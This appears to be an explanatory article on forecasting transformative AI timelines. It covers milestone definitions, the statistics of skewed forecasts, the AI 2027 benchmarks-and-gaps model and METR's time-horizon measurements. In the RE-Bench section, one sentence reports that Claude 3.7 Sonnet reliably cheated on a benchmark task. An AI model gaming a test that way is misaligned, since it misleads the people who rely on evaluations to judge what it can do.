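# Transformative AI timelines: forecasting the steps from superhuman AI research to broad technological change

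## Transformative AI and the milestones that lead to it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the world is at least comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Forecasters usually divide the path to it into stages in which AI takes over the coding at AI companies, then the research itself, then nearly all cognitive work, and finally changes technology and the economy as a whole. A forecast of when AI will reach one of these stages is called a timeline. The stages may be years apart, so a date means little unless the forecaster says which stage it refers to.

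### An effect the size of the Industrial Revolution

Holden Karnofsky set out the term in 2016 for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's *Some background our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* contains two definitions. The rough one is AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Under the detailed one, AI counts if it fits any of these descriptions:

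- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages.
- It is itself the driver, for example as surveillance or autonomous weapons.

Karnofsky conceded that neither definition strictly implies the other, and that both leave plenty to judgment.

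Readers tend to underestimate the scale of change that "transformative AI" refers to. Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* charts six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. These changed much more after the Industrial Revolution than after the Black Death or the two world wars. People who talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually mean a far smaller change than the first.

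The definition concerns AI's effects, so a system can meet it without resembling a human mind. Karnofsky gives the example of an AI that lacks many human abilities but can read the scientific literature, generate hypotheses and design experiments well enough to speed up science as much as the Scientific Revolution did. However, nobody can run a test to show that a system meets the definition. Historians might settle the date long afterwards, but that is of little use to anyone planning now, so forecasters look for nearer milestones based on what AI can do.

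### Why "AGI" is too loose to date

The obvious candidate is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever a human mind can. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, announced the AGI era. Days later, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. Neither gave a definition or a test (AGI Society, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called the term extremely vague shortly before, according to *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026).

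AI companies also define AGI differently. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Google DeepMind, as 吴 recounts, grades AGI in five levels and splits it into ten cognitive dimensions, while Anthropic uses the term "powerful AI" instead. Two Google-linked researchers, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, argued in 2023 that language models had already achieved AGI. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks today's systems still fall short because they must read the whole internet to learn what they know. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* compares these views, which place the arrival of AGI either several years in the past or at an unknown point in the future.

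Even on a single test, a model's score can depend on the software used to run it. On ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model in an unfamiliar environment without telling it the rules, Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that kept its reasoning between requests. A forecast of when AI would "pass" the test would have had to specify which software the model used.

Hanna and Bender (2025) conclude in *The Myth of AGI* that "AGI" refers to no particular imminent technology and that its definitions mostly suit the people who offer them. That is a good reason to drop the term, but a weaker reason to give up on forecasting dates, since narrower questions do have answers. Those questions still need careful definitions. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra warns in Planned Obsolescence that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can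 easily double or triple the median forecast, which is the time by which they give it even odds of arriving.

### The milestones in order

The most detailed set of definitions comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario of a fast path to superintelligence. Two papers accompanied the scenario. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defined the superhuman coder, and *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defined most of the later milestones. The group later added the Automated Coder. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer test for the superhuman AI researcher.

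| Milestone | Test |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | The leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. |
| Superhuman coder (SC) | With 5% of its computing budget, the company could run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer. |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | 2025 version: AI does the best human researcher's job, with the same thirtyfold speed and numbers. 2026 version: the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. |
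| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | AI exceeds the best human researcher by twice the margin by which the best exceeds the company's median researcher. |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI matches or beats the top human experts in virtually every kind of cognitive work. |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | AI exceeds the best professional by twice the margin by which the best exceeds the median one, at virtually every cognitive task. |
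| Broad technological and economic change | AI drives a transition at least comparable to the Industrial Revolution. |

To reach the superhuman coder milestone, a company with 100 research engineers would need to be able to run 3,000 agents on a twentieth of its computers, with each agent working 30 times as fast as the best engineer. Together, the agents would do as much coding as 90,000 such engineers. An Automated Coder doesn't require anything close to this number or speed of agents, and the AI Futures Project treats the superhuman coder as the somewhat stronger milestone.

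The "margins" in the table are ratios, so doubling a margin means squaring the ratio. If the best researcher's work is worth four times the median researcher's, a SIAR's work is worth sixteen times the best researcher's.

Cotra describes three levels of automation in a sector of the economy. Machines reach adequacy when they can produce anything at all by themselves. Farming has not reached this level, because output would fall to zero if every person left. Machines reach parity when losing them would hurt output more than losing the people, and supremacy when output would rise if the people left, as in computer chess. AC is a parity test for coding, and the 2026 version of SAR is a parity test for research that compares machines with the world's best researchers. At parity, people may still be better at many important subtasks, so a company could pass the AC milestone and still have good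 reason to keep its engineers.

No company actually faces the choice in the AC test, and a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected to the test for this reason. Firing the engineers might ruin a company, set it back, or save it money, and the reader could not tell which of these points the milestone marks. One of the forecasters acknowledged the weakness but said the alternatives they had considered all seemed worse. Another reader called the TED-AI definition useless without a meaning for "virtually", since the last few percent of tasks may be by far the hardest. In the group's forecasting model, a TED-AI could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company. That number helps, but it is a judgment, and a forecaster who chose 99% might get a noticeably later date.

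Only part of the order is logically necessary. SC cannot come after SAR, because coding is part of AI research. But broad change could begin before ASI if AI transforms one important field early, or long after it, because an economy needs mines, factories and power stations as well as thought. Cotra applies the same three thresholds to "AI production", the whole chain of chips, chip factories and power plants that AI runs on, and expects machines to master it only after they have mastered AI research.

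### An AI that codes well and chooses badly

Suppose an AI writes all of a company's code but has poor judgment about which experiments to run. It passes the AC test, and it also passes the SC test if it is fast and cheap enough, because the SC definition covers carrying out experiments but explicitly excludes devising and ranking them. It fails the SAR test and therefore the TED-AI test.

It lacks research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and interpreting their results. Human scientists would have to supply that while each directing a large team of AI coders. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that in such a company coding would go about 100 times faster, but AI progress as a whole only about 5 times faster. Other parts of the work, such as waiting for experiments to finish and discussing what they mean, would hardly speed up.

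If coding takes up a fraction *f* of the research cycle and becomes 100 times faster, the whole cycle becomes 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/100) times faster. If coding is half the cycle, the speedup is just under 2. Even a speedup of 5 would require coding to take up about four-fifths of the cycle, or researchers to use the faster coding to work differently. Kokotajlo and Lifland build their figure from several gains from working differently, and they admit that nobody knows the true total.

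An AI might skip this lopsided state entirely. Lifland and Jurkovic gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher, or very close to one, and they expected it to have at least the research taste of a median researcher at a leading company. Some of the evidence from 2026 does suggest lopsided abilities. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts very strong performance on huge programming jobs, provided that the results are easy to check and the work needs few new ideas. But the AI Futures Project cites preliminary results in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste. Those results come from tasks with checkable answers, which are seldom available when choosing a research direction.

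### Four dates for one capability

"When will AI do X?" can mean at least four things, and arguments about timelines often turn out to be about different ones.

The earliest date for a milestone is when the capability first exists inside a company, which is the date the AI 2027 papers forecast for the superhuman coder. People who judge the state of AI by released models alone learn of it later. Anthropic began using its model Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before its public debut on 7 April. Lifland and Jurkovic had estimated the typical gap at 1.2 months, with an 80% range from about a week to six months. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, as relayed by AGI Society, an internal model stronger than the newly released Astra generated the proof,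 and Astra then formalised and checked it.

The second date is release, and the third is wide use. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who see AI as a "normal technology", distinguish invention, innovation and diffusion. A review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, gives an example in which a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and diffusion is the slow process of getting law firms to adopt the tool. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan further divides diffusion into early adoption and the later adaptation of people and institutions to the product.

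The fourth date is when effects show up in the physical world or in economic output. Forecasts of transformative AI are easily mistaken for forecasts of this date. Open Philanthropy gave at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, but Muehlhauser explains that the new industrial revolution might only be more or less locked in by then, rather than complete.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* that a technology spreads only as fast as people and societies adapt, however quickly the underlying research moves. Their argument is strong for the third and fourth dates but has less force against a forecast that AI will speed up AI research, because the company that builds the system also uses it and doesn't have to persuade other firms to adopt it. A company could even keep a superhuman AI researcher to itself, in which case the release date might never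 come.

### Effective compute, timelines and takeoff

AI improves for two main reasons. Developers use more training compute, meaning more arithmetic operations to train a model, and they find better algorithms and data, which get more ability out of each operation. Effective compute combines the two. It is the amount of training compute that developers would have needed to reach the same ability with the methods of some fixed base year:

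effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a company uses four times as much compute as before, and its new methods need half as much compute for the same result, its effective compute has grown eightfold.

The measure is convenient but less reliable than the formula suggests, because it requires judging when two models are equally capable, and different tests of capability give different efficiencies. The AI Futures Project also doubts that a single number for training compute still determines what a model can do. In August 2026 it began to display progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index instead, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In the project's model, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds a fixed number of points to the index.

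Software can also improve faster than hardware, because a company can apply a better algorithm almost at once, while a better chip design takes a long time to reach mass production. This is why forecasters pay close attention to a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips.

That possibility belongs to takeoff, the period from the automation of AI research, or of its coding, to superintelligence (ASI). A timeline gives the start of takeoff, and a takeoff forecast gives its length. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed a superhuman coder in March 2027 and no growth in training compute, and estimated that ASI would follow about a year later, with an 80% range from June 2027 to beyond 2100. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) instead measures takeoff from the arrival of the superhuman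 AI researcher, so a "one-year takeoff" by that definition excludes the time between automated coding and that researcher.

### Who uses the dates, and who publishes them

Karnofsky's estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years was important to Open Philanthropy's decision to make AI risk a major priority. Timelines also matter to governments, since a legislature can wait for evidence before it writes rules if it expects automated AI research in fifteen years, but not if it expects it next year. Companies must decide how much to spend on chips and safety research before they know what their next models will do. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think the companies are not on track to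 make such a system safe. Narayanan and Kapoor object to planning around such milestones, arguing that an announcement of AGI would give businesses and policymakers nothing to act on.

Forecasts come from small research groups such as the AI Futures Project, individual researchers such as Cotra, surveys, prediction markets, professional forecasters, and METR, which tests what AI systems can do. Forecasters disagree even when they use the same definition. For the superhuman coder, Lifland's median in April 2025 was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028. Three professional forecasters at the firm FutureSearch had a combined median of 2033, with an 80% range from 2027 to beyond 2050.

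## What a dated forecast claims, and how the lengths of stages add up

A timeline forecast spreads probability over many dates, so quoting a single year from it leaves out most of the forecast. FutureSearch's median of 2033 for the superhuman coder, for example, means its forecasters thought one was about as likely to arrive before late 2033 as to arrive later or never. Their 80% range ran from 2027 to beyond 2050, with a 10% chance on either side.

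### Median, mode and mean

The median is the date by which the milestone has a 50% chance of having arrived. The mode is the most likely date. The mean is the average of all the possible dates, weighted by their probabilities. All three coincide on a symmetrical bell curve, but timelines are right-skewed, with a long tail of late dates. This is because a milestone that nobody has reached can't arrive before today but could arrive at any later date. The skew usually puts the mode earliest, then the median, then the mean.

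The most likely year in a forecast can be well before the median. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's distribution for Top-Expert-Dominating AI peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. Someone who reported his forecast as "2028" would be giving a date by which he thought the milestone would probably not have been reached.

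Forecasters rarely quote a mean. Even a 5% chance of "never" makes the mean infinite but barely moves the median. An upper limit such as ">2050" covers both a long delay and no arrival at all, without showing how the forecaster divides the probability between them.

Skew also means that evidence of slow progress can leave a forecaster less certain than before. When a reader asked whether another year of data would narrow the forecasts, the AI Futures Project replied that it should on average, but not necessarily. If progress turned out slow, the remaining probability would spread over more years, and computing power and research staff would grow more slowly in those later years.

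### Why the title was "AI 2027"

The best-known date in this field, 2027, is a mode. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year when they published it, and that their medians were somewhat later. Those medians implied that 2027 would probably turn out to be too early.

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the medians that Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have held over the years. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the group began its first draft of AI 2027 in January 2024. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because of the "benchmarks and gaps" argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing, but the group kept the story set in 2027. Lifland's median was 2031 when AI 2027 was published.

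A scenario has to be set in some year, and the most likely year is a reasonable choice if the authors explain that this is how they chose it. They did, though not prominently, and newspapers read the title as a forecast with a deadline. When the group published a new model in December 2025, several articles compared the old modal year with the new model's output and reported a delay of several years, part of which came from switching statistics.

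A reader who follows only the modes can also miss most of a change in a forecast. In May 2025 Lifland corrected the benchmarks-and-gaps model after outside feedback. According to Lifland and Jurkovic's appendix, the median date for a superhuman coder became fifteen months later, moving from December 2028 to March 2030. The modal year had been 2027, and after the correction 2027 and 2028 were about equally likely.

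### What the forecast assumes will not happen

Many timelines are conditional. Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast for the superhuman coder assumed no large catastrophe such as a pandemic or nuclear war, no slowdown by governments or AI companies, and no major disruption of supply chains. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project announced that its future forecasts would assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier supporting documents had implied that the dates allowed for political and other non-technical delays, but some of its forecasters had been leaving such delays out.

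"When could this happen if nobody holds it back?" is a different question from "When will this happen?" To get from one to the other, a forecaster has to estimate how likely a slowdown is and what it would do:

P(by 2028) = P(no slowdown) × P(by 2028, given no slowdown) + P(slowdown) × P(by 2028, given a slowdown)

Suppose someone gives a milestone a 60% chance of arriving before 2028 if nobody slows down. They also think there is a 30% chance of a slowdown, which would cut the chance of arrival by then to 10%. Their overall chance is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 45%. Their median date conditional on no slowdown is therefore before 2028, while their unconditional median is later, even though both reflect the same beliefs about the technology.

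In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In the same post they called for such a slowdown. If it happens and the AI arrives later, the forecast will be untested, because its condition was not met. They didn't quantify "substantial", so people might disagree about whether the forecast still applied after a three-month pause. Older forecasts don't explicitly state the same condition, so some of the apparent change between them and the most recent ones may come from the change of question.

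### Adding up uncertain stages

A forecaster who can't date a distant milestone directly can split the path to it into stages, estimate how long each will take, and add up the estimates, though adding uncertain lengths is harder than it seems.

Take three stages that must happen one after another. For each, the forecaster's median is 12 months and the 80% interval is 3 to 48 months. These numbers fit a lognormal distribution, which forecasters often use for durations. Its logarithm follows a bell curve, so a stage is as likely to take more than four times its median as less than a quarter of it. With median *m* and spread *σ* (the standard deviation of the logarithm):

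mode = *m* × e^(−σ²)  and  mean = *m* × e^(σ²/2)

Here *σ* is about 1.08. That gives each stage a mode of 3.7 months and a mean of about 21.5 months.

Adding the most likely length of each of the three stages gives about 11 months, and adding their medians gives 36. But if the stages are independent, the median of the total is about 50 months. The total then has only about a one-in-three chance of being under 36 months, and about a 1% chance of being under 11.

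This happens because the distributions are skewed. A stage can finish at most 12 months earlier than its median, since it can't take less than zero time, but it can run years over. Any of the three stages could have a long delay, and a quick stage elsewhere seldom makes up for it. Means, unlike medians, add up exactly, so the mean of the total is about 65 months.

A story that takes the likeliest next step each time is, in effect, adding up modes, and so it runs early. Kokotajlo and colleagues did write *AI 2027* one period after another, then scrapped the draft and repeated the process. The example exaggerates the danger for them, however. Their year also matched the peak of their overall distributions, and the mode of a total is much later than the sum of the modes: around 30 months here, rather than 11. (How likely the whole story is, with all its details, is a separate matter.)

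The same arithmetic explains a warning from the AI Futures Project about its website. Running a forecasting model once with every input at its median sometimes gives a significantly different date from running it thousands of times with random inputs and taking the median result. In the three-stage example, the single run would give 36 months, and the many runs would give a median of 50 months.

The calculations so far treat the stage lengths as independent, which is seldom realistic. If AI turns out to be bad at learning without clear feedback, for example, that will probably slow several stages at once. The table shows how the total changes when the logarithms of the stage lengths are correlated.

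| Correlation between stages | Median of the total | 80% interval | Chance of finishing within 11 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 months | 21 to 122 months | 1% |
| 0.7 | 40 months | 12 to 140 months | 9% |
| Perfect | 36 months | 9 to 144 months | 14% |

Correlation between the stages widens the range and brings the median earlier. With perfect correlation, the three stages are all fast or all slow together, so their medians add up. The mean stays at 65 months whatever the correlation. A forecaster who assumes independence will therefore give too little weight to both very early and very late dates.

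This also assumes that each stage must end before the next begins. If all three could run at the same time, the total time would be the length of the longest stage, and the median would drop to about 29 months.

### From RE-Bench to a superhuman coder

The benchmarks-and-gaps model applies this method to the superhuman coder. It starts from a test of AI research engineering and identifies what an AI that had mastered the test would still lack. Lifland gave significantly more weight to this model than to the simpler one published alongside it, which extends the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete.

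The test is RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems from METR, such as making code for a graphics chip run faster. A score of 0 matches the starting code, and 1 matches a solution by human experts. The median human scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the problems, dropping one because a model could do well on it by luck, given enough attempts, and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. They defined "saturation" as a score of 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human would get in eight hours.

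The model then works as follows:

1. Draw a date for saturation. Lifland and FutureSearch used an 80% interval from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic one from August 2025 to November 2026.
2. Draw the lengths of seven gaps between saturation and the superhuman coder, in months of progress at the 2024 pace, with a correlation of 0.7.
3. Convert those months into calendar time. Progress speeds up as AI begins to help with research, but growth in computing power halves from 2029, and the human contribution slows at about the same time.
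4. Subtract a month or so for the gap between internal and public models.

Each milestone includes all the earlier ones and adds one difficulty, so the estimate for each gap covers only the extra time needed after the previous milestone. This avoids counting the same progress twice when skills improve at the same time. The table gives medians in months, with 80% intervals in brackets. The FutureSearch column combines two forecasters' estimates.

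| Gap | What the AI must newly manage | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Month-long coding projects with clear instructions and tests | 18 (2–144) | 12.7 (1.7–48) |
| Engineering complexity | Changes of over 20,000 lines, in files that total over 500,000 | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
| Feedback loops | The same work with no tests and only a vague description of the goal | 6 (0.8–45) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
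| Parallel projects | Several codebases that have to work together | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
| Specialisation | The actual projects inside AI companies | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
| Cost and speed | 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 (1–48) | 13.5 (4.5–36) |
| Other | Whatever the list leaves out | 5.5 (1–30) | 14.7 (2–58.8) |
| Sum of the medians | | 42.5 | 74.6 |

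Step 3 shortens Lifland's 42.5 months considerably, because he assumed that AI would be making algorithmic progress about 8.5 times faster by the time the superhuman coder arrived. In the model, half of all progress comes from better algorithms and half from more computing power, which AI doesn't speed up. If the speedup starts small at saturation and grows gradually, 42.5 months of progress take roughly 22 calendar months. Adding that to a saturation date around the end of 2026, the middle of Lifland's interval, gives autumn 2028. The full simulation gave December 2028.

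FutureSearch's median from the same model was January 2032. A difference of 32 months at the 2024 pace became 37 calendar months, even though AI speeds up research in the model. One likely reason is the assumed slowdown in computing power and staff, which affects forecasts with longer gaps but not most of Lifland's simulated paths that finish by 2028.

Less of this rests on data than the name suggests. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the pseudonymous blogger titotal examined the code and found that nothing in it calculated the saturation date from RE-Bench scores. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores, which pointed to saturation in 2026, but the simulation used each forecaster's own interval. Lifland told titotal that the curve had "informed" those intervals. The curve depended on a guess that scores would level off at about 2.0. When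 titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the fit implied that AI had almost reached it already, at a score of about 0.6.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* (2026) reports that the best recorded score at the end of 2025 was 1.13, and that some of the strongest models had not been tested. The modellers were right to reject the low ceiling, which titotal had not believed in either. But the complaint about the saturation date stands, and it also applies to most of the model's other inputs. The model is best understood as a careful record of several people's judgements, which is better than a bare guess because a critic can see which judgement to dispute.

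### Where FutureSearch disagreed

FutureSearch's forecasters used the same method, broadly accepted the saturation forecast, and even gave a shorter time-horizon gap than Lifland did. But they thought most of the other gaps would be longer, for reasons that Dan Schwarz, one of the group, has explained.

The biggest disagreement was over feedback. Coding AIs learn largely from work that a computer can check, for example by running tests. Real research projects often have vague goals and no tests. Lifland expected an AI that could handle month-long projects to have most of the skills it needed for vaguer ones. He also admitted that progress on easily checked benchmarks had repeatedly surprised him, while the practical effects had been smaller than he would have expected. Schwarz offers a rough argument for a longer wait. If a task takes people six months, and developers need people to produce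 examples of it or check the results, then building an AI to do it is unlikely to take much less than six months.

Lifland's estimate for this gap shows how much the inputs depend on guesswork. He guessed that losing the ability to make several attempts at a problem and keep the one with the best score would add 1 to 18 months. He multiplied this by 2 to 10, because real tasks give even less feedback than that, and then by 10 to 50%, because an AI that had passed the earlier milestones would have solved much of the problem already. This gave a median of 6 months, with an interval from 0.8 to 45. On a lognormal with those limits, the mean is about 21 months but the most likely length is about two weeks, so a scenario that used the most likely length would allow only that long for the hardest gap on FutureSearch's list.

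For large codebases, Lifland treated the number of lines an AI can handle as another quantity that keeps doubling. FutureSearch thought that very large changes differ in kind from small ones, so developers might need a new way of training that uses artificial examples, which would take time to get right.

Lifland and Schwarz disagreed about how fast the price of a given level of AI performance falls. Lifland relied on an estimate of about fiftyfold a year, with some evidence of faster declines, while Schwarz expected closer to tenfold. Making an AI 30 times cheaper would take about 10 months at the faster rate and 18 months at the slower one.

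Evidence could eventually settle each of these questions, but not a bare disagreement between 2028 and 2032. The feedback question seems the most important. Epoch AI makes a related point about the starting point, arguing that RE-Bench tasks are "clean", with quick feedback and little going on in parallel, so a high score doesn't show that AI can automate research.

### The gaps nobody listed

Critics of the method object that people have always been bad at identifying what AI still lacks when it passes a test but doesn't have the ability the test is meant to measure. Mastery of chess once looked like a large part of general intelligence. Each time AI passes a test, they argue, researchers discover new things it can't do, so a list of gaps made in advance will always be too short.

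The forecasters had partly anticipated this. Their list includes a gap for "other" difficulties, and they sampled the gaps with a positive correlation, so a simulation with one unexpectedly hard gap tended to have several. FutureSearch's main candidate for the unlisted difficulty was teamwork, which would require agents on the same project to choose an approach, divide the work, and combine the results.

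Whether the allowance is big enough depends on how incomplete such lists usually are. The medians for Lifland's six named gaps sum to 37 months, and he gave a 10% chance that the "other" gap would exceed 30 months. FutureSearch's medians sum to about 60 months, and it gave a 10% chance that "other" would exceed 58.8 months. So both gave at most about a 10% chance that the difficulties they had missed would take as long as the summed medians of the gaps they had listed. Someone who thinks past lists covered only half of the problem should want a much larger allowance.

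The correlation is a weaker answer to the objection. It makes very long totals more likely, which is right if the list reflects a shared misunderstanding of how AI learns. But it doesn't add any missing stages, and it makes the median earlier, as in the three-stage example. The median would move later only if the list or the gaps were longer.

After running the model, the forecasters used their judgement to adjust its dates for whatever they thought it had left out. Lifland moved his median from 2028 to 2030, Jurkovic from 2027 to 2028, and FutureSearch from January 2032 to November 2033. In August 2026 Lifland still thought the adjusted 2030 looked closer to the truth than the model's December 2028. Three months later, he and his colleagues were forecasting a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If they are right, the model's unadjusted date was closer than his adjusted one.

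## Extending a measured trend until it reaches a milestone

The simpler of Lifland and Jurkovic's two models takes one measured quantity, the length of task that AI can complete, and extends its growth to the length the forecaster thinks a superhuman coder would need. METR's measurements of this quantity are much firmer than the guesses about gaps that the other model uses. But the milestone lies far beyond anything METR has measured, so the forecast date depends heavily on how the forecaster continues the curve.

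### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, where "length" means the time skilled people need. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure. They worked in four steps:

1. They collected 170 tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software and machine learning. The shortest take a person about a second, and the longest about 30 hours.
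2. Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempted most of the tasks, spending 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For 21 tasks the researchers had to estimate it.
3. AI agents attempted each task about eight times.
4. For each AI, the researchers fitted a curve of success against task length and read off where it crossed 50% and 80%.

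One three-second task is to pick out which of four files is a shell script. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

The curve is logistic, which means that success falls smoothly from near 100% on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

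Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. In March 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which fits β = 1. The same curve gives the model a 20% chance of completing a four-hour task.

Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, but that both doubled at about the same rate. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) converts this gap of about two doublings into time. At one doubling every seven months, AI needs about 14 months to go from completing a kind of task half the time to completing it 80% of the time.

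METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to the difficulty of the task, and that agents usually finish several times faster than people do. People often misread it as meaning that an AI can work unattended for two hours. An AI with a two-hour horizon can also have much better or worse than even odds on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

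Task lengths also depend on who is timed. METR times skilled workers who are new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues tested real tasks from METR's own codebase, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the AI agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times. So an "hour-long" task might take someone who knows the code well between 3 and 12 minutes.

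### From an hour to a day

The March 2025 results showed the 50% horizon doubling about every seven months since 2019, when GPT-2's horizon was about two seconds. Kwa and colleagues were more confident in this slope than in any one model's horizon, because a set of tasks that happens to be easy for AI raises every model's horizon together and leaves the slope largely unchanged.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. The table gives the doubling times before and after the change.

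| Models released | Original tasks | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 197 days, keeping the old estimates for models before 2023 |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The recent trend became steeper partly because the new tasks changed the estimates for models that METR had already tested. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. A forecaster who extended the 2023 trend would have got an earlier date with the new tasks, even though no AI had improved in the meantime.

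The enlarged task set soon became too easy, with few tasks long enough to separate the best models. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. From May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's November 2026 update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is a roughly tenfold increase per year. They also reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

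Models did worse on tasks that required judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Simple extrapolation did fairly well in 2026. In January, Ajeya Cotra forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% range of about 15 to 40 hours. By March, after the Opus 4.6 result, she considered her software forecasts much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR then measured 27 hours in November, which is close to her original median, though the new tasks make the comparison inexact. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of version 1.1, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement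 learning (training by trial and error on work that can be scored) took up a sizeable share of spending on computing. The November figure shows no slowdown yet.

The growth rate is also more robust than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with allowances for uncertain human times and failed human attempts, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but that is only 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the latest rate. The doubling time itself could be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

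### Three inputs and a formula

If the doubling time stays constant, the extrapolation is one line:

time to milestone = doubling time × log₂(required horizon / current horizon)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still to come. A forecaster has to supply the doubling time, the horizon the milestone requires, and the shape of the curve (whether later doublings take as long as earlier ones).

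In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. They estimated a doubling time of 4.5 months (80% interval 2.5 to 9 months), a compromise between the seven-month doubling time since 2019 and shorter recent ones.

Jurkovic's median estimate of the required horizon was 1.5 months of work, and Lifland's was ten years. Lifland judged that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six months on real work, timed on the best people with strong incentives. METR's tasks are tidier than real work and its timings come from newcomers, so he multiplied the six months by 20 to convert it to METR's scale. His 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years.

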